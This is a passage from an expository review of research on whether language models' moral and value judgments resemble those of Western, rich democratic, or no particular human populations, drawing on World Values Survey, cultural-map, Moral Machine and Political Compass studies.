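Atari and colleagues used Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which had 94,278 respondents in 65 nations after cleaning. They put the survey's questions to OpenAI's GPT and collected 1,000 answers to each, about as many as a national sample provides. Cleaning these answers left 262 variables. They then grouped populations by the similarity of their answers. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan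 and Kyrgyzstan.

The study's most quoted figure is a correlation of −0.70 between GPT's similarity to a country and that country's cultural distance from the United States. Similarity fell as distance rose. The researchers scored similarity by correlating GPT's answers with each country's average human answers across all the variables. The cultural distances, available for 49 nations, came from a 2020 paper by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, which used a statistic adapted from population genetics. The statistic measures how much of the variation in people's survey answers lies between two populations rather than within each, so two populations that answer identically have a distance of zero.

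The −0.70 correlation comes from survey answers, although the abstract of *Which Humans?* ties it to cognitive tasks. The distances also come from World Values Survey answers, so the two quantities are not independent. A program that copied the American averages would produce a strong negative correlation, because countries that answer unlike Americans would also answer unlike the program. The −0.70 therefore shows again that GPT resembled Americans more than it resembled people in distant cultures. The result is real, since a program that copied Pakistani averages would have produced nothing like it, but it shouldn't count as a finding separate from the clusters.

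In a separate cognitive task, GPT had to say which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. WEIRD respondents are more likely to pair hair with beard, which belongs to the same category, while people elsewhere tend to pair hair with shampoo, which is used on it. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The researchers also asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am …". It mostly listed personal traits, as WEIRD people do when they describe themselves, while people in many other societies more often mention family and social roles. These results suggest that GPT's Western leaning extends beyond opinions, but neither task involved a moral judgment.

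### Where models fall on the cultural map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed models on Inglehart and Welzel's map. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 covers five GPT models that OpenAI released between 2020 and May 2024. The researchers asked each model the ten questions behind the map, which cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn. They converted the answers into coordinates by the method used for people's answers, then measured each model's straight-line distance to 107 countries and territories.

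All five models were nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. The prompt told each model to answer as "an average human being" or used a similar phrase, which assigned it a role with no nationality. Taken literally, this meant estimating typical human opinion, and Finnish opinion is not typical of people worldwide. The models may hold Nordic values, or they may overestimate how widely people share them.

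Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, naming each country in turn.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries brought closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

The last column can mislead because it counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. GPT-3 moved closer to 80 percent of countries, but its average distance fell by only 0.28. The three newest models moved closer to a similar share of countries (71 to 81 percent), but their average distances each fell by at least 0.85.

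Naming Jordan cut the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordanian opinion from 4.10 to 0.36. The model could reproduce Jordanian opinion quite accurately, so a lack of information about Jordan doesn't explain why its default was so far away. Naming Finland increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra, which had also been close to the default, ended up more than two units away when they were named. The Finnish result is evidence against the claim that GPT-4o repeats Finnish opinion. Its default is in the Nordic part of the map, but probably not because it learned what Finns think.

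In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, several Chinese models and one built for Arabic. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten all landed in the self-expressive half of the map, but their scores on that axis varied widely. GPT-4o scored 3.66 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.28.

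The researchers also tried friendly and combative versions of the prompt. The change in tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to the gap between some countries. The study is therefore fairly dependable on which half of the map a model falls in, but not on which country it is closest to.

In June 2026 *The Economist* published the broadest test of recent models, "Godless hippies". It gave 25 models the World Values Survey and plotted the results on the same two axes. Tunguz (2026), an investor's commentary on the article, reports that most of the models were in the self-expressive half but were surprisingly far apart. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was next to Qwen 3.6 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-4o was close to R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but R1 and its successor, V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the traditional-secular axis.

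These results fit the prediction that a Chinese model can lean the same way as an American one. They fit less well with the idea that all models get the same opinions from one body of Western text. Two models from one company presumably learned from similar text, yet they differ on religion and tradition, which suggests that later training affects a model's opinions a good deal.

### Opinion by country, language and period

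*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison across countries by Anthropic, which makes Claude. It introduced a set of survey questions called GlobalOpinionQA and used them to test a Claude model. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to the opinions of people who speak those languages, according to the summary in Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. Nguyen and Ahmad note that gaps also remained when the prompt asked the model to represent a particular country. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covered a single model and later studies have reached a different result on the effect of language.

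Liu and colleagues, who presented their work at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 opinion questions from Wave 7 in 66 countries. They had each model give a percentage for every answer option. They then measured how much of that percentage would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to match a country's real answers. For a question with N options, the score is

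1 − (distance moved) / (N − 1)

Suppose a question has four options, and half of a country's people choose option 1 and half choose option 2. If a model puts all its probability on option 2, half of that probability must move one step to match the country's answers. The distance is 0.5, and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

GPT-5 matched countries best on average, with a score of 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. On a question with four options, its answers were off by an average of about a third of the gap between adjacent options for Americans and nearly two thirds for Egyptians. China was among the six countries DeepSeek-R1 matched worst, even though its developer is Chinese.

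DeepSeek-R1's best matches also included Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, which would not be expected if the model were repeating Western opinion. Liu and colleagues suggest that it picked up indirect signals about Slovakia and Mongolia from regional media. Another of their results points to a simpler explanation, because the average of all the countries' answers matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia even better than DeepSeek-R1 did. Opinion in these countries is close to the world average, so a model that gives middling answers would match them even if it had learned nothing specific about them.

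The same check weakens the American result, because the worldwide average matched American opinion about as well as DeepSeek-R1 did. The better evidence of a leaning is that DeepSeek-R1 matched several other developed countries more closely than the average did, and matched Egypt, Libya and Myanmar less closely. An answer in percentages may also be closer to a prediction of how people in general would respond than to the model's own judgment.

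Contrary to the 2023 study, Liu and colleagues found that asking in a country's own language brought the models' answers closer to those of its people in more than 82 percent of comparisons. But the gains were modest. The average score for China across the eight models rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese, and to 0.859 when the prompt also told the model to answer as a Chinese person.

Liu and colleagues tested which period's opinions the models match by comparing their answers with three waves of the survey (2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022). GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave best. The comparison covered only countries that each model already matched about as well as the worldwide average did, so it doesn't show whether the models reflect recent opinion in countries they match poorly, such as Egypt. For the well-matched countries, it suggests that the models express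 recent opinion rather than that of a generation ago. The researchers suspect that the cause is either present-day raters or the larger supply of recent text online.

### How much of this evidence concerns morality

Most questions in the World Values Survey do not ask for a moral judgment. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) counts the survey's items by topic, and only 23 of the 279 concern ethical values and norms. The rest cover topics such as trust, religion, security, migration and politics. A model could therefore disagree with Americans on every ethical item and still resemble them overall. Atari and colleagues report that GPT was particularly close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

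The cultural map has a similar problem, because only two of its ten questions, those on homosexuality and abortion, ask whether an act is justifiable. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says that some of the survey's questions are more about respondents' experience than their values, and this is true of some of the other eight. People in a prosperous country may report being happy because their lives are going well, and people in a democracy may have signed petitions because it was safe. A language model has no such experience, but if it says that it is very happy and has signed a petition, it moves toward Sweden on the map without having expressed a view on right and wrong.

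Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, avoid this problem by using only the 19 justifiability items and the current moral foundations questionnaire. They compared ten American and ten Chinese models, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, with thousands of people in the two countries.

Before comparing ratings, they rescaled each person's and each model's to have the same average and spread. Their similarity measure therefore works like an ordinary correlation, so a model that rated everything two points more justifiable than Americans do would score as just as similar to them as a model that gave identical ratings.

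Every model matched Americans better than Chinese respondents on both instruments. On the World Values Survey items, the average similarity was about 0.30 higher for Americans. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese companies. This analysis excludes five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, because they consistently refused to answer some items, such as whether abortion is justifiable. Most of them answered when the prompt gave them a nationality, and the pattern stayed the same.

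Haslett and colleagues then removed one question at a time to see which ones produced the gap. Homosexuality mattered most, followed by parents beating children, casual sex and claiming benefits without entitlement, while abortion and divorce had smaller effects. Compared with the Chinese respondents, the models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality, casual sex, abortion and divorce, and less accepting of beating children and wrongly claiming benefits. Removing the question on homosexuality shrank the gap by only about a tenth, so the leaning doesn't depend on one controversial topic, and it extends to acts unrelated to sex.

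The result from the moral foundations questionnaire is harder to interpret, because the average Chinese answers were also slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Some of the models' apparent American leaning on this questionnaire may therefore come from the samples or the measure. However, Haslett and colleagues report that each of the 20 models leaned substantially more toward American answers than the Chinese average did.

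This study is the most direct evidence here for the Western-opinion view, since it concerns moral judgments and includes models from outside the West. But it compares only two countries, so it can only show which of the two a model resembles more. The same models might resemble Uruguayans or Japanese people even more.

### Western countries or rich democracies

Countries that are culturally close to the United States also tend to be rich, well schooled and democratic, and a model could resemble them for any of these reasons. Atari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT's similarity to each country and the country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The correlation with economic output per person was the same. They present these results as support for their conclusion, since WEIRD countries are by definition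 rich and educated. But both correlations are stronger than the −0.70 for cultural distance from the United States, so GPT's answers followed development at least as closely as they followed American culture.

Whether cultural distance explains anything beyond development depends on how strongly the two are correlated across countries. If the correlation were −0.8, controlling for development would shrink the −0.70 to about −0.06, and cultural distance would add almost nothing. If it were −0.6, about −0.45 would remain. Both values are invented, but they show how much the Western reading depends on this correlation, which people who argue for it usually leave out.

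Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the components of WEIRD. They gave survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely people's answers matched the model's. They then compared this ranking with separate rankings of how Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic the countries are. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

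In all five models, how well the model matched a country correlated most strongly with how democratic the country was. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.42 for democracy, 0.28 for being Western, 0.24 for education, 0.17 for wealth and 0.15 for industry. Democracy's lead over being Western may be an artifact of the measure. "Western" is a yes-or-no label, so large groups of countries tie, and a tied ranking can't reach a correlation of 1. Even if a model matched every Western country better than every other country, the correlation would be about 0.7 at most. Relative to that maximum, 0.28 is nearly as strong as democracy's 0.42.

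The low figure for wealth conflicts with the 0.85 that Atari and colleagues report for economic output. The two studies used different models and measured similarity differently, one from average answers and the other from the full spread of answers to each question. The role of wealth is uncertain until someone runs both measures on the same models.

The models' positions on the map suggest that secularism is not the main reason they resemble Western countries, since they don't all score high on the secular axis. In the study by Tao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o leaned secular, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average and GPT-4-turbo leaned traditional. The models were much more alike in their self-expression values, such as tolerance and trust. *Measuring the Machine* reports that, across countries, those values correlate with indices of democracy at about 0.83 to 0.90.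 The models therefore lean most consistently toward the values of stable democracies. Most of these countries are Western, but Japan and Uruguay are stable democracies too, so comparing the models with their people would be a good test of whether the models also favor specifically Western views.

### Whether a Western leaning is a fault

Zhou and colleagues asked what might be lost if developers removed models' Western leaning, which critics usually treat as a bias to be removed. They had three language models judge whether each of the five models' survey answers violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters, and counted a violation when at least two of the three found one. To check these judgments, two of the researchers classified 150 answers by hand and consulted an expert where they disagreed. The judges matched the final classification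 91 percent of the time.

Some of the answers were ugly. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is at all times. Respondents in less WEIRD countries were more likely to give such answers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that moving models away from WEIRD values risks making them more discriminatory, but their figures only partly support this. The table ranks the models from most to least Western by their correlation with the Western label, then gives the percentage of each model's answers that violated each charter.

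| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

BLOOM, the least Western model, had the most violations under the Universal Declaration, but it had fewer than GPT-3.5, the most Western model, under all three regional charters. GPT-4 had the fewest under all four documents, which may have more to do with its ability or its later training than with its culture. BLOOM was also an old model by 2025, and some of its violations may have come from picking options haphazardly. BLOOM and Qwen both rated stealing property as somewhat justifiable, and no survey suggests that tolerance of theft is a non-Western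 value.

The count of violations is questionable. The judges marked GPT-4 and BLOOM down for answering that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in their country's elections, but that answer describes unfair elections, and a person who gives it may be complaining about them. The two human annotators also disagreed over whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbors violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing a violation from a culturally specific view is difficult and often subjective.

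A deeper reply is that human rights are not a neutral standard for judging between cultures, because people disagree about what they include. On this view, defending a Western leaning by appeal to rights assumes the values in dispute. Saudi Arabia abstained when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, objecting to its articles on equal rights in marriage and the freedom to change religion. Among the regional charters, the African one gives more weight to collective rights, and the Southeast Asian and Arab ones to state sovereignty and local values. Haslett and colleagues make a similar point about the apparently uncontroversial aim of making models harmless. A model's answer that it is unjustifiable for parents to beat their children reflects a particular view of harm, since some parents believe that beating does children good.

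The reply has limits. Governments in Africa, the Arab world and Southeast Asia adopted the regional charters themselves, and Zhou and colleagues describe all of the charters as committed to dignity and equality. People within a country also disagree. In Tajikistan, only 23 percent of respondents said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 91 percent in New Zealand. A model that adopted the majority's answer would represent Tajik opinion better, but its answer would contradict the views of Tajiks who reject such violence, including some wives.

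Much of the models' leaning toward Western opinion is also on questions that have nothing to do with rights. When Zhou and colleagues asked about confidence in institutions such as the police, GPT-3.5 chose "quite a lot", as did 60 percent of Germans. Only 31 percent of Libyans gave that answer, and 48 percent had little or no confidence. A model that assumes a Libyan user trusts the police may give her bad advice about whether to report a crime.

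## The case that the answers match no human population

GPT-3.5 gave the same answer about the police as most Germans, but its answer to the next question may match another population's, and its answer to the one after that may match none. On the no-population view, we should expect this. Supporters of the view make two claims, which need different evidence. One is that a model has a stable moral profile unlike that of any population. The other is that a model has no stable profile, so comparing it with a population is a mistake. The two claims can be true of different judgments or different models, but not of the same judgment, because answers that change with the wording of a question don't form a stable profile.

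### Machine bias

Julien Boelaert and colleagues argued for a version of the first claim in *Machine Bias* (2025). They sorted World Values Survey respondents from five countries and three waves into 687 groups by country, wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They then gave models an interview-style description of a member of each group and asked about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the results with the original materials and tested newer models in the same way.

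The models hardly adjusted their answers to the person described. On happiness, the typical distance between two groups of people was 0.115, on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (opposite extremes). The typical distance between the answers the open model Mixtral-8x7B gave for two groups was only 0.033. A model with a nearly fixed answer will be close to whichever groups happen to answer that way, and Boelaert and colleagues found that these groups varied arbitrarily between models and topics. If so, researchers who ask only a few questions may mistake a coincidental match for a bias toward some group.

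The newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, did little better. Da Silva and colleagues compared them with a trivial baseline that used the average of all the groups' answers as its prediction for each group. The baseline was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 combinations of model, question and answering method. In a few combinations, the models' answers varied more between groups than people's did, but the differences were nearly always between the wrong groups.

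This is weaker evidence about morality than it first appears, because none of the four questions asks for a moral judgment. Describing a respondent is also a form of cultural prompting, so the study measures how well a model can imitate people and provides little evidence about the model's own moral judgments.

Other researchers have also found that models' answers vary too little. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension, while the human data were markedly different. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists six studies in which models' answers varied less than people's. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), chat-style models that answered the same question 200 times varied less than human respondents. But one person who answered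 a question 200 times would also vary less than 200 people. Low variation shows that a model is a poor substitute for a population, but some real person might still give the same answers.

### Close to rich countries, but how close?

*Whose Values Prevail?*, a 2025 Cognitive Science Society conference paper by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, tests whether a model favors WEIRD populations and cites Boelaert and colleagues for the opposing view. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 questions on social values and attitudes from Wave 7 and measured how far its answers were from those of people in 64 countries and territories.

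These distances were smaller for countries that were more Western, educated, industrialized, rich or democratic, which suggests that the model's errors were not arbitrary. When the researchers put all five measures into one regression, only wealth (a standardized coefficient of −0.47) and being Western (−0.32) still predicted the distance. Naming the country in the prompt weakened this pattern but did not remove it. The model also represented Russia and major East Asian populations fairly well.

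Qi and colleagues' result on wealth agrees with Atari and colleagues' finding but conflicts with the weak correlation that Zhou and colleagues found. Qi's and Zhou's teams both compared full distributions of answers, so the choice between averages and distributions probably doesn't explain the conflict.

This is good evidence against arbitrary errors, at least for one old model, but it is not evidence that the model matches rich Western countries, since its answers could be closer to theirs than to other countries' and still match none of them. Atari and colleagues themselves described GPT as an outlier among human populations. Qi and colleagues chose an older model partly because newer ones such as GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities, which were hard to compare with the spread of opinion in a country.

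A better test is whether models differ from countries more than countries differ from one another. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made this comparison for five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions in 15 countries. They told the models to answer as people from a particular country would. With one prompt, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt optimized on sample answers, it was still 1.94 times.

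However, a model that gives single answers will look distant from every country if the researchers represent each country by its average, as they probably did here. Suppose two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on a question whose four options count as 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The countries are 0.10 apart, but any single answer is at least 0.12 from both. A typical citizen's answers would look distant for the same reason. This effect probably can't fully explain the ratio of 6.14, but it may fully explain the ratio of 1.94.

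The result also seems to conflict with the cultural map, where GPT-4o was only 0.36 units from Jordan when the prompt named Jordan. The map reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so a model and a country can land on the same point while disagreeing on many of the questions. The comparison across 180 questions is a stricter test of whether a model matches a population.

### Inaction and "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) provide the most direct evidence for an unusual moral profile in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, published in *PNAS*. They first gave 22 dilemmas to models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of a group,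 such as whether a household should save water in a drought, the models were more altruistic than the Americans. In the other 13, which were moral dilemmas such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work, the models endorsed inaction more often than the Americans did. They preferred inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so respect for rules doesn't explain the preference.

In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas and found that most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", while the human participants did not. For example, a model with this bias might answer "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" and, in a separate conversation, "no" to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", advising silence the first time and reporting the second. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, gave the same results.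 The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the only model without the "no" bias.

The models' preference for inaction fits the claim that they have a distinct profile. But in their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared the models only with Americans, and Americans were much more willing to act than Chinese or Japanese participants in the 42-country trolley experiment. A model that is more reluctant to intervene than Americans could therefore still be within the human range. Ruling this out would require giving the same dilemmas to people in countries where reluctance is common.

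The bias toward "no" is better evidence for the second claim, because the model's verdict depends on how the user phrases the question. The bias also seems to have little to do with morality. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Braun, who gave models 37,975 variations of questions about classifying legal texts. When the questions were in English, the models again leaned toward "no", whereas people answering surveys tend to agree with whatever they are asked.

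### How a habit of choosing one position can look like a moral preference

Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's program had placed the features unevenly between the two choices in his original Moral Machine dilemmas. In the dilemmas about group size, choosing "Case 1" spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times, a ratio of three to one.

In 400 dilemmas with this ratio, an imaginary model that always answers "Case 1", regardless of who dies, would spare the larger group 300 times (75 percent) and the smaller group 100 times (25 percent). Its AMCE for saving more lives would therefore be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, not far below the human figure of 0.6 or 0.7. Because other features were also unevenly placed, the same model would seem to prefer pets to humans and the old to the young.

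If we swap the two outcomes in every dilemma and ask again, "Case 1" spares the larger group only 100 times. Over both rounds the model has spared the larger group 400 times out of 800, so its AMCE is zero and the false preference is gone. A model that chose only by the number of lives saved would have spared the larger group all 800 times.

Most real models are probably in between. Suppose a model chooses by position in 60 percent of the dilemmas and spares the larger group in the other 40 percent. In the original order alone, its AMCE is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70, which happens to equal one of the human figures. Averaged over both orders, it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Averaging removes the effect of position, but we can't tell from the remaining 0.40 whether the model has a mild preference in every dilemma or a strong one that position often overrides.

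### Which moral choices survive rewording

Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of dilemmas and ran several models on it. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, picked "Case 2" at least 95 percent of the time and were close to neutral on many features. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still had preferences, though many differed from those in Takemoto's study.

The researchers then put each dilemma to four open models in 16 ways. They swapped the labels or the outcomes, changed the punctuation between parts of the prompt, and asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving". The labels were either "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Mistral 7B changed its choice in 10 percent of dilemmas when the labels swapped places but in 78 percent when the outcomes did, so it was mostly choosing by position. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, changing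 its choice in an average of 16 percent of dilemmas with the "Case" labels and 25 percent with the letters.

Even so, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6 percent of dilemmas. That figure understates the model's reliability, because a model with an independent 87 percent chance of keeping its answer on each of the 15 rewordings would keep it on all 15 only about 12 percent of the time. The models also generated text with some randomness, so their answers would sometimes have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

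The results for single features are more informative. The table covers dilemmas in which only one of the six contrasts between characters varied. For each rewording, the researchers compared the answer to the original prompt with the answers to the reworded prompt under two sets of labels. The table shows the average percentage of dilemmas in which the three answers did not all agree. If each answer were chosen by coin toss, that would happen 75 percent of the time.

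| Contrast | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives or fewer | 30 | 45 | 22 |
| Humans or pets | 36 | 56 | 16 |
| High or low status | 47 | 59 | 45 |
| Fit or less fit | 55 | 59 | 59 |
| Young or old | 56 | 54 | 59 |
| Women or men | 66 | 67 | 70 |

Llama 3.1 70B fairly consistently favored humans and saving more lives, but its choices between women and men were close to random. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for complex moral reasoning. A more charitable reading is that the model favors neither sex, as Gert's account of common morality requires, and so has no reason to choose consistently when a prompt forces a choice. The inconsistency on age is harder to defend, because visitors to the Moral Machine strongly favored the young.

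### Offering a neutral answer or none at all

An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pair of 11 countries. When the prompt offered four answers, each favoring one country, GPT-4o again ranked the countries. When the researchers added "no preference" as a fifth answer, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. So the forced choice produced the ranking, at least in part. Valuing lives equally looks like common morality, but a habit of choosing the middle option would produce the same answers.

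They also reversed the order of answers on the 180 opinion questions, and asked the models for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison doesn't show how far people's answers would move if an interviewer reversed the order for them.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how models respond to the Political Compass Test when they are not forced to choose an answer. The test is an online quiz with 62 propositions on economics, society, religion and sex, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave models this quiz told them to pick one of the four. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models tested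 gave no valid answer to any proposition. Of 100 invalid replies the researchers read from the ten models in the study, 95 percent stressed that the model could not hold an opinion, and 63 percent argued both sides.

Small changes in wording changed the models' answers even when the prompt forced a choice. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view". Across ten near-identical wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B on 14. The researchers then asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. No proposition moved the other way, which suggests a general shift toward disagreement in free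 text more than separate changes on each topic.

Both models stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the quiz's chart however the researchers worded the multiple-choice questions, although their positions within that quarter moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In defense of the quiz, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction across tests. Röttger and colleagues place the models they tested somewhere between having a single stable character and having an endless range of possible ones, because the models gave the same opinion on some propositions whatever the wording.

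### The same act, judged for a judge and a debt collector

A model's verdict can also depend on who seems to be asking. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, July 2026) reports 12,000 conversations with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each, the user mentioned one of 20 professions, from judge to casino pit boss, and discussed ordinary work for four messages without taking a moral position. The user then asked how wrong an act was on a scale from 0 to 100. The ten acts corresponded to Gert's ten rules, so the study tested judgments about common morality.

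Gemini's ratings for killing averaged 99.5 and hardly varied. Its average rating for breaking the law varied by up to 21.7 points depending on the user's profession, and GPT-4.1 mini's varied by up to 36.2. GPT-4.1 mini tended to judge lawbreaking more harshly when the user was a debt collector or repossession agent, and much less harshly when the user was a community organizer. For users in some professions, it rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing, an ordering that few people anywhere would accept.

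Fourie and colleagues repeated each combination 30 times and the differences between professions persisted, so these shifts are not random. They may partly reflect different readings of a vague phrase, since "breaking the law" could bring to mind unpaid debts in one conversation and an unauthorized protest in another. People also adjust to their listeners. But the shifts make it hard to record a model's own verdict. The researchers could not find a neutral baseline, because even a generic opening led the models to attribute a profession to the user. Both models are small and answered without extended reasoning, so the size of the effect in the leading systems of late 2026 is uncertain.

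### What averaging can fix

The standard reply to the second claim is to ask each question in several wordings and both orders, then average the answers. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, with 22 models and 302 dilemmas based on Gert's rules. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. For each dilemma, the researchers used three forms of question in two orders and repeated each version ten times, which gave 60 answers.

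A model that chose purely by position would break the rule half the time on this measure. The typical probability of breaking the rule was below 0.5 in 19 of the 22 models, and it tended to be below 0.25 in newer releases from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. An average below 0.25 would be impossible if position decided most answers. The 2023 study that supplied the dilemmas found models much less decided, so these results are evidence that newer models are steadier. Extended reasoning made little difference.

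However, averaging a model's answers cannot create a view that the model lacks. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43 models on questions from a US census survey and found that they favored answers labeled "A". When the researchers randomized the order of the options, the answers moved toward an even spread across them, regardless of model size. A model that answers this way will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. The result may not carry over to moral judgments, because the questions were about facts such as a respondent's circumstances, which a model doesn't have. Still, it shows why a study should report how much the answers varied as well as their average.

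The steadier models in Sauter and Schirmer's study lend some support to the first claim, because their settled verdicts often differed from people's. The researchers gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people and sorted the verdicts into keeping the rule, breaking it or undecided. GPT-4o mini agreed with the human majority on 65 percent of these dilemmas and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 percent. People's willingness to break a rule rose more when the person at risk was a relative or friend than when the prompt spelled out the benefits. Most models responded more to the benefits. These figures are rough because the studyLcompared so few people and dilemmas. In the hostage dilemma, keeping the rule also means refusing to act, so the newer models' respect for rules may partly be the same preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found.

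### What this means for the earlier findings

The best-supported Moral Machine results are the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer, which changed least when the prompts were reworded. The figures for gender, fitness and age are much less reliable. Oh and Demberg reworded the prompts only for open models, so their results don't show whether a commercial model's preference, such as Claude 3 Opus's strong preference for women, would also change if the prompts were reworded.

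By varying tone, Nguyen and Ahmad showed that a model's nearest country on the cultural map is less dependable than its general location. Atari and colleagues collected 1,000 answers per question, but repeating a question in the same words only reduces the effect of chance. It would not remove any effect of the wording or the order of options.

In Haslett and colleagues' comparison of American and Chinese opinion, a habit of choosing high or low numbers can't make a model both more accepting of homosexuality and less accepting of beating children. The wording of individual items could still produce that pattern, and testing for this would require asking about each act in several ways, as Röttger and colleagues did for sex outside marriage.

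## Whether the answer depends on the moral topic

Rewording a question can show whether a model has a settled judgment, but only acts that countries judge differently can show whether that judgment reflects a shared core or Western opinion. Westerners condemn bribery, as most other people do, so a model that condemns it fits both views. Acts that countries judge alike are still a useful check, since a model that approved of bribery would fit neither view.

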